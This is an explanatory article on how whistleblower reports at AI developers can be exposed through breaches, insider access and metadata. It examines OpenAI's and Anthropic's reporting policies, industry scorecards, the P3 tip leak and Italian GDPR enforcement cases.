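# Keeping AI lab whistleblowing channels safe when internal data is breached

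## What an internal reporting channel is and why a breach endangers its users

An internal reporting channel lets people who work for a company tell it about misconduct or danger inside the company. The channel may be an email address, a web form, a phone line or a designated person in the legal department. Some employers run it themselves, and others pay a hotline vendor, an outside company that receives and stores the reports. AI developers have such channels too. In June 2024, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" when Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* covered criticism from OpenAI's staff. An external channel leads outside the company, to a regulator, a support organisation or the press. A person who raises a concern through either kind of channel is called a reporter, or whistleblower.

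Reporters matter because employees often see wrongdoing well before the public or the government does (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). The people who built a new AI model may be the only ones able to recognise what is wrong with it. But using a reporting channel creates a record that can later be used to identify the person who reported.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer works on a team of twelve at an AI developer that has publicly promised to test every new model for the ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing it. The release date is close, the test would take a week, and the team's manager marks it as done. The engineer finds the results folder empty and files a report that evening through the company's web form, which a hotline vendor operates.

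The form lets the engineer report confidentially or anonymously. In a confidential report, the recipient knows who the sender is and promises to restrict that knowledge. In an anonymous report, nobody tells the recipient who the sender is. A confidential report is easier to investigate, because the investigator knows whom to ask about the empty folder and can judge how the engineer came to see it. But the recipient's promise doesn't bind a thief who copies the vendor's database and finds the engineer's name there. An anonymous report keeps the name out of the database, but its description of the empty folder could still help the thief identify the engineer, since only a few people had reason to open that folder.

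The engineer fears retaliation, meaning harm done to a reporter because of the report, such as dismissal, demotion, exclusion from projects or a lawsuit. Whether the report was the reason is often disputed. In October 2026, three dismissed OpenAI employees alleged that the company had punished them for speaking out on safety or working with outside researchers, and OpenAI replied that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). An employer that wants to punish a reporter has to know or at least suspect who it is, so the reporter's identity is the most dangerous information a channel holds.

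### Three ways of exposure

A breach is access to data by someone not entitled to it, whether an outsider or an insider. In the simplest kind, an outsider gets into the vendor's systems, copies the reports, demands money, and posts the files online when the vendor refuses to pay. The intruder has probably never heard of the engineer and has no interest in the skipped test, but the engineer is still at risk because the manager can download the files.

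Insiders can misuse case files without breaking in. System administrators, human resources staff and company lawyers may all have access for legitimate reasons, and one of them could look up the engineer's report out of curiosity or because an executive asked. The login would be valid, so the security software would raise no alarm, and better defences at the edge of the network would not prevent it.

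The remaining route is to infer the reporter's identity from records that never name them. Many of these records are metadata, which is data about a message other than its content, such as the time of sending, the device, the network address, and the logs of who opened which file. The company keeps most of them for ordinary reasons, such as fixing faults and catching intruders. They become evidence about the engineer only when someone compares them with the report. Inference can follow a theft or an insider's snooping, but it can also happen without a breach, if an employer that has properly received an anonymous report searches its own logs and messages for the author.

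How easily someone can infer who wrote a report depends on the size of the anonymity set, the group of people who could have written it given the available evidence. Suppose the engineer's company has 5,300 employees, roughly the headcount of the AI developer Anthropic in September 2026. Picking one person out of *N* takes about log₂ *N* yes-or-no questions, if each answer cuts the group in half. That is 12.4 questions for the whole company and 3.6 for a team of twelve. So if only the team knew about the test, knowing the report's topic reduces the number of questions by almost nine, even without access to any logs.

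Suppose the file system shows that five of the twelve opened the results folder that week, and the team's chat shows that two of those five had asked when the test would run. The anonymity set is still five, since any of them could have written the report. But suspicion falls more heavily on the two who asked, and a manager can act on it without proof. If the manager leaves both of them off the next project, the engineer has suffered retaliation, and so has a colleague who never reported anything.

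The engineer can't reverse any of this the way someone can change a leaked password. Once the manager knows who filed the report, no technical step removes that knowledge, and deleting the file from the vendor's server leaves every other copy in place. Accurate new evidence can shrink an anonymity set but never enlarge it, so a stolen report that leaves five suspects today may leave one in two years, when a second leak supplies the missing log or somebody runs a better tool for comparing writing styles. Most of the protection therefore has to come before the report arrives, in decisions about what the channel records and who can read it. After exposure, the company and the reporter's supporters can only try to limit the harm.

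### Why AI developers are a hard case

All of this would apply to a bank or a hospital, but three features of AI developers make it worse. The first is that few people may know any given fact. *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (SiliconANGLE, 2025), relaying the Financial Times, described a system of "tenting" at OpenAI, under which only staff admitted to a specific project receive information about it. One insider recalled that "you either had everything or nothing". The system is meant to keep trade secrets from competitors and spies, but it probably also means that access permissions identify the few people who know each sensitive fact. That would make it easier for the company to work out who reported one.

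AI company staff know about more than their own work. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck, a safety researcher outside the companies, guesses that a technical employee probably closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. Buck and Anders also say there that the companies have "some compartmentalization". Hundreds of people may be in a position to complain that their employer is rushing its releases, but perhaps only a dozen can report that a particular test did not run on a particular model, which is unfortunately the complaint an investigator can check.

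Money is the next difficulty. AI developers give much of their pay as equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reported that Anthropic's employees held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each, when the company went public in November 2026.

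That average overstates what is at stake for most staff, since the earliest hires hold so much of the total. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million. With a workforce of about 5,300, this suggests a typical holding of around $10 million, which is still a lot to risk by submitting a report through a web form. Employees who were not founders could sell up to 10% on the first trading day and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings, leaving more than half for later. The pressure seems strong for people whose wealth is still mostly in company stock, but it may ease as they sell, because an employer has little hold over money already in their bank accounts.

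OpenAI's exit agreements showed how a company could use departing employees' equity to keep them quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the agreements banned former staff from criticising the company for life, and that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it (passage reproduced in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the part they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk.

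OpenAI backed down within days of the Vox report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May the company told former employees it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". It also dropped the ban on criticism for most of them, keeping it only where the company had promised not to criticise them in return. Even if OpenAI never cancelled any units, the threat could have kept people quiet while it stood, and Bullock and Arnold note that the company's reversal did not change the law that had allowed it to propose such terms.

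A few weeks later, on 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to let staff raise such concerns openly so long as they protected trade secrets. They also asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation. The signers accepted that staff should use such a process before going public if companies set up an adequate one. Until then, they argued, staff should remain free to go public, and companies should not retaliate against anyone who did so after other routes had failed.

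The signers did not define "verifiably", but it most naturally means that reporters should be able to check for themselves that they are anonymous. In its reply, OpenAI mentioned its integrity hotline and a board-level safety committee. That did not settle whether reporters could make this check, because a hotline can be anonymous by policy and still keep logs that identify its callers.

Six of the thirteen signers withheld their names, including all four who were then working at OpenAI. The only person to sign by name while employed at one of these companies was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The anonymous signers were listed only as "currently OpenAI" or "formerly OpenAI", so on the face of it each one's anonymity set, the group of people they could have been, was almost everyone who fitted that label. Colleagues who knew their opinions could presumably narrow it down further. Even so,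 the signers had an advantage over the engineer, because they all signed the same text about general risks, while the engineer has to say which test, on which model, and how they know.

Finally, many of the harms people at these companies fear break no law. The letter's signers called ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity". Bullock and Arnold work through a hypothetical close to the engineer's case. A routine evaluation finds that a new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and execute devastating cyberattacks. The company, under pressure from competitors, adds safeguards that its own employees consider easy to get around, releases the model and publicly misdescribes the test results. An inventive prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether the company's conduct would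 be illegal. They also doubted that an employee fired for telling the government would have any recourse under the law as it stood when they wrote in 2025.

The engineer's report is a safety-relevant disclosure, meaning a report about danger from an AI system or about a failure to keep a safety commitment, whether or not anyone broke a law. Newer statutes cover some of these disclosures. California's SB 53, for example, protects them only where the risk is catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The engineer can't know whether the skipped test would have pointed to a danger on that scale, because nobody ran it. Reporters who are unsure whether the law covers them can't count on a court to repair the damage once their name is out, so keeping it secret matters much more.

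## Tracing a report through an AI developer's channel

Whether the engineer's name stays secret depends largely on where the report goes after submission. One report soon becomes several documents in different systems, and anyone trying to identify the author needs to reach only the least protected one.

The employer's written policy is the best place to start mapping these copies. One way is to follow an imagined report, such as the engineer's complaint about the skipped test, through the policy, stopping at every verb that moves information: submit, notify, assign, interview, discuss, escalate, close. Nearly all of these steps produce a document. The map should record who can open each document, how long the company keeps it, and whether those answers come from the policy or from guesswork.

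### Eight places where copies collect

The trail starts at the intake form. If the engineer fills it in on a work laptop, the employer's network may log the visit before the vendor receives the report. IT and security staff can usually read these logs, and the log settings determine how long the entries are kept. A whistleblowing policy may not mention the logs.

The vendor's database probably holds the fullest copy of a report. JD Supra's *Improving the Investigation of Anonymously Reported Concerns* describes the usual sequence. The reporter enters the concern in a web form, or tells it to an operator at the vendor's call centre, and gets a PIN for that one case. The vendor's system then forwards a report to the company's hotline team, and the reporter uses the PIN to read the team's reply. The database can therefore contain the original text, any attachments and all later messages. The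 company's case handlers can read all this, and so can some of the vendor's administrators, unless encryption prevents them. How long the vendor keeps the data depends on its contract with the employer, which reporters don't normally see.

Next, someone has to learn that a case has arrived. Universities are a useful stand-in for AI developers here because some publish their instructions to case handlers. Under Auburn University's *EthicsPoint Guidelines*, which cover a case system from the vendor NAVEX, an assigned reviewer gets an email and can then log in to read and edit the case. A picture on the product page for NAVEX's *EthicsPoint Incident Management Software* shows the form for writing such an email, with a field for the body. An email that contains only a link reveals little. But if a handler pastes in a summary of the allegation, the mail server stores that summary too, and assistants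 and mail administrators may be able to read it for as long as the company keeps email.

Reviewers are then likely to use the company's chat system to ask each other quick questions, such as who runs the cyberattack tests. A private thread hides the question from most colleagues, but administrators can often export it, and a search tool with broad permissions may index it. The company's general chat settings determine how long the thread is kept, regardless of how sensitive the case is.

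The investigator's notes may reveal more than the report. To find out why the results folder is empty, an investigator will probably list the people who had access to it and interview some of them, so the notes can end up listing the people who could have filed the report (the anonymity set). The notes may also be stored outside the case system, on the investigator's own drive, with no rule for when to delete them. According to JD Supra, investigators usually switch to ordinary email and phone calls once reporters identify themselves. This suggests that confidential reports spread into less protected systems sooner than anonymous ones.

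A report can also reach a personnel file. The University of Arizona's *Ethics and Compliance Hotline Guidance* (2025) has the compliance office add a human resources (HR) representative to a case where it sees a potential need. Discipline for the manager would go into the manager's file, and a later retaliation complaint would probably put the report into the engineer's own. HR staff can read these files, and employers commonly keep them for some years after a person leaves. NAVEX advertises that its case software links to employers' HR systems and has searches that connect one case to another. It also encourages employers to log "open-door" reports, which are concerns raised in person, so an employee who only talked to a manager can still appear in the database.

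If a lawsuit looks likely, company lawyers issue a legal hold, an instruction to preserve every relevant record. The hold suspends routine deletion and may bring emails, chats and notes together in one archive. In-house lawyers, outside firms and their contractors can search that archive until the dispute ends.

The board may get a summary. It will usually leave out names, but it may mention which team the complaint came from. Directors and the staff who prepare their papers can read it, and companies tend to keep board papers for a long time.

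### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI first published its policy in October 2024, when it was three pages long. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026), dated 12 January, is thirteen pages long. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's scorecard of AI companies, still used that version for OpenAI's grades in July 2026.

OpenAI employees can report misconduct to a manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports by voice or in writing. OpenAI prefers that employees raise AI safety concerns through ordinary discussion at work, but they can escalate to Compliance or the Integrity Line.

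The engineer's complaint fits both categories, and the choice between them determines who reads the report. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, its published safety framework, as a safety concern, and skipping a promised test could qualify. Marking the test as done looks more like an intentional violation of OpenAI's testing policies, which the company lists as misconduct.

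If Compliance treats the report as a misconduct complaint, it goes to an investigation team after a check for conflicts of interest. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people, discusses the findings with HR and then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on an outcome. If Compliance treats the report as a safety concern, subject matter experts read it, and it may go on to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not consider this safety review a formal investigation.

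The few people who understand a skipped cyberattack test well enough to review the complaint may be on the engineer's own team. The policy has no rule about removing identifying details before an expert reads a report. In a late 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI reported that it can consult internal experts, with procedures that shield case details "where necessary". It did so by choosing an option the institute had written, and employees can't find the procedures in the policy.

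| Copy | Readers under OpenAI's policy | Not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Intake form | Compliance, which manages the Integrity Line | What data about the device or network the form collects |
| Vendor database | Compliance | The vendor's name and its staff's access |
| Notification email | The team assigned to the case | Whether the email may contain the report's text |
| Chat thread | People with a need to know | Whether handlers may discuss cases in company chat |
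| Investigator's notes | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security | Where the notes sit and who else can open them |
| Personnel file | HR, which often works with the investigators | Whether a report goes into anyone's file |
| Legal archive | No specific readers | Who can search it |
| Board summary | The Audit Committee, or the Safety and Security Committee | How much detail directors receive |

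OpenAI gives no retention period for any of the eight. Its deadlines are for communicating with the reporter. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. For some complaints, including retaliation, it may also contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case, so someone has to keep a way of reaching the reporter at least that long.

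OpenAI promises anonymous users of the Integrity Line that "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". This covers only OpenAI's access, so the vendor could still hold metadata that a thief might take. George Washington University's *Reporting and EthicsPoint Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* makes the broader claim that the university's NAVEX hotline collects no identifiable information, including network addresses. Neither promise covers the employer's own logs. OpenAI's policy links to the Integrity Line at a public web address, which should open on a personal phone, and also through what looks like an internal shortcut. An employee who clicks the shortcut on a work laptop may leave a trace at OpenAI before reaching the hotline. Reporters can't verify for themselves what a hotline or an employer records.

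OpenAI's most detailed confidentiality rule is in an appendix for the European Union. It promises that OpenAI will share a reporter's identity, or information that could reveal it, only with authorised staff unless the reporter explicitly consents or the law requires disclosure. This would plausibly protect details such as who had opened the results folder. Staff in the United States have only the general promise that OpenAI shares information with a limited number of people on a "strict need-to-know basis".

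The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, criticised this difference. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also notes that OpenAI doesn't rule out claiming attorney-client privilege (the right to keep communications with lawyers out of court) over discussions of a report. In a retaliation case, the company could then consult records that the whistleblower can't see.

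AIWI nevertheless called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company, and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. One improvement was giving Compliance a central role. In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had described a conflict of interest when reports go through the legal team that would defend the company. The change may be smaller than it looks, since OpenAI's announcement of the new policy still lists Legal among the teams that handle reports.

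### Anthropic's policy on noncompliance

In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy for reporting noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), anonymous reports go through NAVEX's EthicsPoint hotline to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan. If a report concerns that officer, it goes to Anthropic's president.

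A reporter at Anthropic can thus find out who will read the report first, which is harder at OpenAI. But the alternative recipient, the president, is also an executive. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic zero out of ten for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, presumably for this reason. Its example of a good arrangement is a direct line to the board's audit committee.

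Anthropic guarantees anonymity only inside the NAVEX tool, so an anonymous reporter who answers a follow-up question by email or in person is no longer covered. Another version of the policy planned a reporting route through Slack, a workplace chat service. Slack messages normally show the sender's account name, and the employer controls the archive, so this route would suit confidential reports at best, not anonymous ones.

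Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it released an update to the December text internally in February 2026, with more reporting channels and a way to ask informally about possible violations. The institute lists a version dated 24 March. Informal questions should help an engineer who isn't sure whether a skipped test counts as a violation, but they also create records that may include the engineer's name. If an anonymous report on the same subject arrives a week later, the recipient will naturally suspect the engineer who asked.

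The update matches version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Someone making a report has to check which commitments were in force when the test should have run.

The engineer's report might also fall outside the policy's scope and have to go elsewhere. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, the RSP's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. Cyberattacks fall under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so a skipped cyberattack test at Anthropic might not violate the RSP. Anthropic says it has a broader internal whistleblowing policy for breaches of law and company policy, but that policy isn't public, so outsiders can't trace where the engineer's report would go. The Hub also lists a general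 forum for suggesting safety improvements, where many people would presumably see a concern from the start.

Anthropic commits to "both internal and external reviews" of how well it follows the noncompliance policy. AIWI welcomed this as a first among frontier AI companies, though it had no details of what the reviews would measure. The reviews are riskier for reporters if outside reviewers see case files rather than only totals, because each reviewer who holds a file is another possible source of a leak.

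### What other developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute scores each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items covering channels, protections, investigations, governance and AI safety. It bases the scores on public documents and the companies' survey answers. The earlier scores below come from its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| Company | Public material, mid-2026 | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
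|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on RSP noncompliance | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Raising Concerns Policy | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct, harassment policy | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | Brief statement | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Code of ethics | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | Brief statement | Not scored | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | None found | 0.0 | 0.0 |
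| Z.ai | None found | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Google DeepMind scored slightly above OpenAI without publishing a whistleblowing policy, because the Future of Life Institute gave it credit for survey answers. Those answers may be accurate, but an employee can't hold the company to the text behind them. Companies can also interpret the survey's checkboxes generously. In late 2025, Google DeepMind told the institute that it had a public policy, citing Google's code of conduct, but the institute concluded that it had none.

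In the same survey, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported technical protections for anonymous reporters and confidentiality commitments for named ones. Google DeepMind chose an option that mentioned only the technical protections. xAI said that it allowed anonymous reports but did not specify technical measures. It listed managers, HR and the legal department as internal recipients, with no route to the board. In 2026 Google DeepMind reported no changes and xAI didn't respond, so xAI's score is still based on its old answers.

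Meta told the Future of Life Institute that its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy is available to staff, and that it is developing a further protocol for AI risks. Under that protocol, all reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Employees could report anonymously, but a complaint about a rushed release would reach senior people who may well have approved the release. The institute's links to Meta's and OpenAI's hotlines lead to the same web domain, which suggests that the companies share a vendor. If so, one theft of the vendor's data could expose reporters at both.

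The scores need checking against the documents. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes exactly that. It also assigns zero wherever it finds no information. All nine companies got zero for a data retention and deletion policy and for a secure documentation system with an audit trail. Some may have good internal rules on both, but a reporter choosing a channel can't rely on rules that nobody outside the company has seen.

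In July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, that calls on AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. *AI Companies*, the campaign's appeal, ranks transparency in levels. At the lowest, a company says only that it has a policy. At Level 1 it publishes the policy, and at Level 2 it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and the number of retaliation complaints. AIWI argues that policies contain no trade secrets, and cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about their cases. The Information reported that the initial reaction to AIWI's efforts "wasn't entirely friendly".

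Publishing a whistleblowing policy also protects reporters, because employees can read it at home without getting onto a company list. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if someone had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing. If that is right, the company has a list of people with an interest in reporting before any report exists, and training records belong on the map too. Publishing Level 2 figures needs more care, because a table showing a single report from a small department would help any reader narrow down who made it.

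### Questions to put to any policy

Where the policy gives no answer, write "not stated" and ask someone outside the company, such as an independent lawyer, before filing a report.

- What is the date of the policy, and which safety commitments does it cover?
- Which vendor runs the hotline, and does the form open on a personal device?
- Does the promise of anonymity cover what the vendor collects, or only what the employer can see?
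- Who reads the report first, and who reads it if that person is the subject?
- May handlers copy the text of a report into email or chat?
- Does anyone remove identifying details before technical experts, HR or managers read it?
- Does the company need the reporter's consent to pass on their name, or details that would point to them? In which countries?
- Do follow-up questions stay inside the anonymous tool?
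- Does the company keep records of informal questions, training attendance and conversations with managers?
- How long does each copy last, and who deletes the ones outside the vendor's database?
- Can the company's lawyers withhold the records from the reporter in a retaliation case?
- How much detail do the board and outside reviewers receive?
- Does the system log everyone who opens the case file, and who checks that log?

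## Learning from breaches of reporting systems and AI companies

A company can answer most of those questions with a promise that a reporter has little means of checking. Leaks and official inspections let outsiders see what a system actually stored. The largest recent leak was of crime tips, but the system that stored them worked much like a company hotline.

### P3 Global Intel

P3 Global Intel, a Texas company, collects anonymous tips for thousands of clients, including police forces, schools, the US military and Crime Stoppers programmes. In March 2026, Straight Arrow News' *Millions of ‘anonymous’ crime tips exposed in massive Crime Stoppers hack* reported that hackers had taken more than 8.3 million P3 records, dating from February 1987 to November 2025. People send tips by phone, on the web or through an app, and get an ID number and a password for checking on the tip later, just as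 a hotline vendor gives a whistleblower a PIN.

P3's sales material promised that "each tipster's identity will remain anonymous at all times". The hackers gave the data to Straight Arrow News and to DDoSecrets, a nonprofit that archives leaks. Straight Arrow News reporters found personal information about tipsters throughout the files, along with tip IDs and passwords in plain text and chat logs between tipsters and the people handling the tips. One man they contacted confirmed that he had sent a tip they had found from 2023. This is fairly good evidence that the data is genuine, although P3's owner had not confirmed a breach when the story ran.

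The readable passwords are dangerous mainly in cases that are still open. Someone with a tip's ID and password could presumably log in, read what the police had written since the theft, and reply as the tipster. Changing every password would stop this, but it would also lock out the tipsters, since an anonymous system may have no other way to send them new ones. Many systems avoid the problem by storing only a scrambled version of each password, which is enough to check a login but hard to turn back into the password.

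An anonymous system can still collect names through its chats with tipsters. In the chat logs, a woman enlisting in the US Army in 2020 used P3 to report that a recruiter had sexually assaulted her, and asked to stay anonymous. An official replied that without more identifying information it would be "nearly impossible" to investigate. A tipster who supplies that information puts their identity into the vendor's database, despite the promise of anonymity. Rewards also leave a trail to tipsters, because some of the messages told them where to collect their cash.

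Other tips could identify their authors even without a name. One Californian who reported a family of drug traffickers asked the police not to mention a tip, because "they would know where it came from". The tipster evidently knew that few other people could have sent it. An engineer who reports a skipped test is in the same position, and encrypting only their names would not protect either of them if a thief could still read the tips.

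The hackers' other claims are harder to assess. In a note, they listed numerous vulnerabilities that they said contradicted P3's assurances about its security. Mailyn Fidler, a law professor who studies cybercrime, said P3's practices were "substantially subpar" if the hackers' account was true. The hackers also had an obvious motive to embarrass the company, since they were openly hostile to the police in their note and told people to stop helping them. So there is good public evidence of what P3 kept in readable form, but only weak evidence of how the hackers got in.

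The evidence for P3's tracking feature falls between the two. The hackers showed Straight Arrow News a screenshot of a confidential help page for P3's customers, which describes an option called "Session Information Disclosure". The option is off by default, but if a customer turns it on, P3 stores session information from web and mobile tips, including network addresses, for up to 90 days. The customer can then formally request it in cases of serious misuse, such as a tipster threatening to kill someone.

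This option has a reasonable justification, since a school that receives a shooting threat through its tip form needs to find the sender quickly. But Straight Arrow News could not establish what would stop a client from abusing it, such as a police officer trying to find out who accused him of misconduct. It is also unclear how many clients turned it on. Tipsters could not tell whether it was on, because the setting was on the client's account.

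The P3 case is therefore useful for testing how companies word their promises. OpenAI, for example, tells anonymous users of its hotline that it cannot access metadata that would identify them. An employee could reasonably ask whether the vendor could start recording that metadata, and whether OpenAI could request it. If a vendor can collect addresses at a client's request, the reporter's anonymity depends on the client not making that request.

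P3 also kept tips far longer than it kept addresses. The stolen records span almost 39 years, and the oldest presumably came from earlier systems, since the web did not exist in 1987. Emma Best, a co-founder of DDoSecrets, criticised the "endless retention" even of tips that investigators had disregarded. An old tip is rarely much use to the police, but the tipster may still live near the people named in it. The leak also exposed home addresses, criminal histories and Social Security numbers of people whom tipsters had accused.

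The theft was so large partly because P3 served so many clients. More than 30,000 schools and nonprofits used the software, and none of them could have prevented a break-in at P3 by securing its own network. An AI developer that hires a hotline vendor takes on the same kind of risk.

### Three Italian cases

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. In three cases between 2020 and 2022, it fined a university, an airport, a hospital and two software suppliers over reporting systems. The evidence is stronger than in the P3 case because it comes from a regulator with the power to inspect. In two of the three cases, however, the Garante punished weaknesses in a system with no reported leak.

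The leak occurred at Sapienza University in Rome. According to Enforcement Tracker's *Sapienza Università di Roma*, an entry in a database of GDPR fines, the university made the identities of two people who had reported possible wrongdoing available online. Its reporting system lacked the access controls that would have limited this information to authorised staff. The Garante fined the university €30,000 in January 2020. No attacker was involved, and the leak exposed two names rather than 8.3 million records, but for those two reporters it was as bad as a hack.

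Bologna Airport's reporting system was not adequately protected against unauthorized access. Enforcement Tracker's *Aeroporto Guglielmo Marconi di Bologna S.p.a* lists two technical faults that the Garante found in 2021. Users reached the reporting application without a secure protocol such as HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. The application also stored reporters' identities, their reports and any attached documents without encryption.

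The two faults would have exposed reporters to different people. Without HTTPS, anyone who controls part of the network between the browser and the website can read the data passing through it. For an employee using an office computer, that includes the employer's network administrators, who could in principle have read a report before the airport's case handlers did. The unencrypted storage exposed reports to anyone who could get into the database on the supplier's cloud service.

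The airport defended itself with arguments that other small organisations could easily make. According to the German data protection blog datenschutz-notizen, it said the data was of "little use" to outsiders and that the probability of a threat was "extremely low". It had received few reports and considered the cost of further protection disproportionate. The Garante rejected these arguments and fined the airport €40,000, partly because it had never carried out a data protection impact assessment, the formal study of risks that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. The blog suggests that the outcome, or at least the fine, might have been different if the airport had set out its reasoning in such an assessment.

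The airport was probably right that most outsiders would have had no interest in its reports, but it left out the people who work there, who were the most likely to want them. An AI developer also has curious insiders, and foreign intelligence services and competitors would very much like to know about its safety problems.

HTTPS would have hidden the content of a report from the airport's network, but it doesn't hide which computers connect to the reporting site. The Garante found this problem at Perugia's public hospital when it inspected the reporting systems that Italian employers used most, according to a summary published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The hospital's firewall, which filters traffic between its network and the internet, logged connections to the reporting application. Anyone with access to the logs could therefore track the application's users, including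 potential whistleblowers.

A record of a visit to the reporting site doesn't prove that the visitor filed a report, but combined with other evidence it can strongly suggest who did. Suppose the engineer from the skipped test opened the reporting form on a work laptop, and that five people, including the engineer, had opened the empty results folder that week. If 1% of the company's staff visit the reporting site in any week, and the other four are no more likely to visit than anyone else, there is a 0.99⁴, or about 96%, chance that the engineer is the only one of the five who visited the site.

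Even if one employee in ten visited the site each week, that chance would be about 66%. The true figure might be lower, because colleagues who found the same empty folder could have visited the site for the same reason. The employer could make the comparison from its own records.

The hospital probably recorded its staff's visits to the reporting site unintentionally, because firewalls commonly log connections unless somebody thinks to exclude a site. The hospital also hadn't told employees how it processed their data when they reported misconduct, so they had no warning to use another device. And it had mishandled the login details for the official who received reports when a new person took over the job. If a login still works after its owner leaves the post, a former case handler may be able to keep reading reports.

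The Bologna and Perugia cases also involved companies that whistleblowers were unlikely to know about. The airport's supplier, which Enforcement Tracker names as aiComply, failed to tell the airport about two subcontractors it used to process data. The hospital's supplier, Isweb, relied on a hosting provider without the contract terms that the GDPR requires. An employer might check its supplier carefully and still not know which companies store the reports.

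The Garante fined aiComply €20,000, and Isweb and the hospital €40,000 each. With the fines on the university and the airport, the total is €170,000, which would be trivial for a large AI developer. The three cases can't show how common such faults are, because all three ended in fines. But the faults were basic, and at least one was in a system popular enough that the Garante chose to inspect it.

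### Intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers have also had break-ins. The accounts of them concern technology and business data more than reports of misconduct, but the break-ins still matter to whistleblowers because the intruders got into the kinds of systems where copies of a report can end up.

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, a 2024 New York Times article carried by The Star, bases its account on two people familiar with the incident. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also did not tell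 the FBI, since they thought the hacker was acting alone and knew of no link to another country's government.

OpenAI's current policy encourages employees to raise safety concerns through ordinary discussion at work. An employee who does so in an internal forum leaves a signed, dated statement that many colleagues can read and a hacker might read too. The Times's sources described stolen technical details and did not mention complaints. But the executives' reason for keeping the breach quiet concerned customers and partners, so it's not clear that stolen safety messages would have changed their decision.

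The theft also led to a dispute about retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo afterwards arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said the company cited a leak of other information but had a political motive. OpenAI said his security concerns "did not lead to his separation". A more secure channel would have made no difference to him because he had raised those concerns openly.

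In July 2026, a small Indian security firm called Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes Hacktron as saying it combined two critical vulnerabilities to take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts. The firm also said it reached OpenAI's internal code repository before reporting the flaws to the company, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026).

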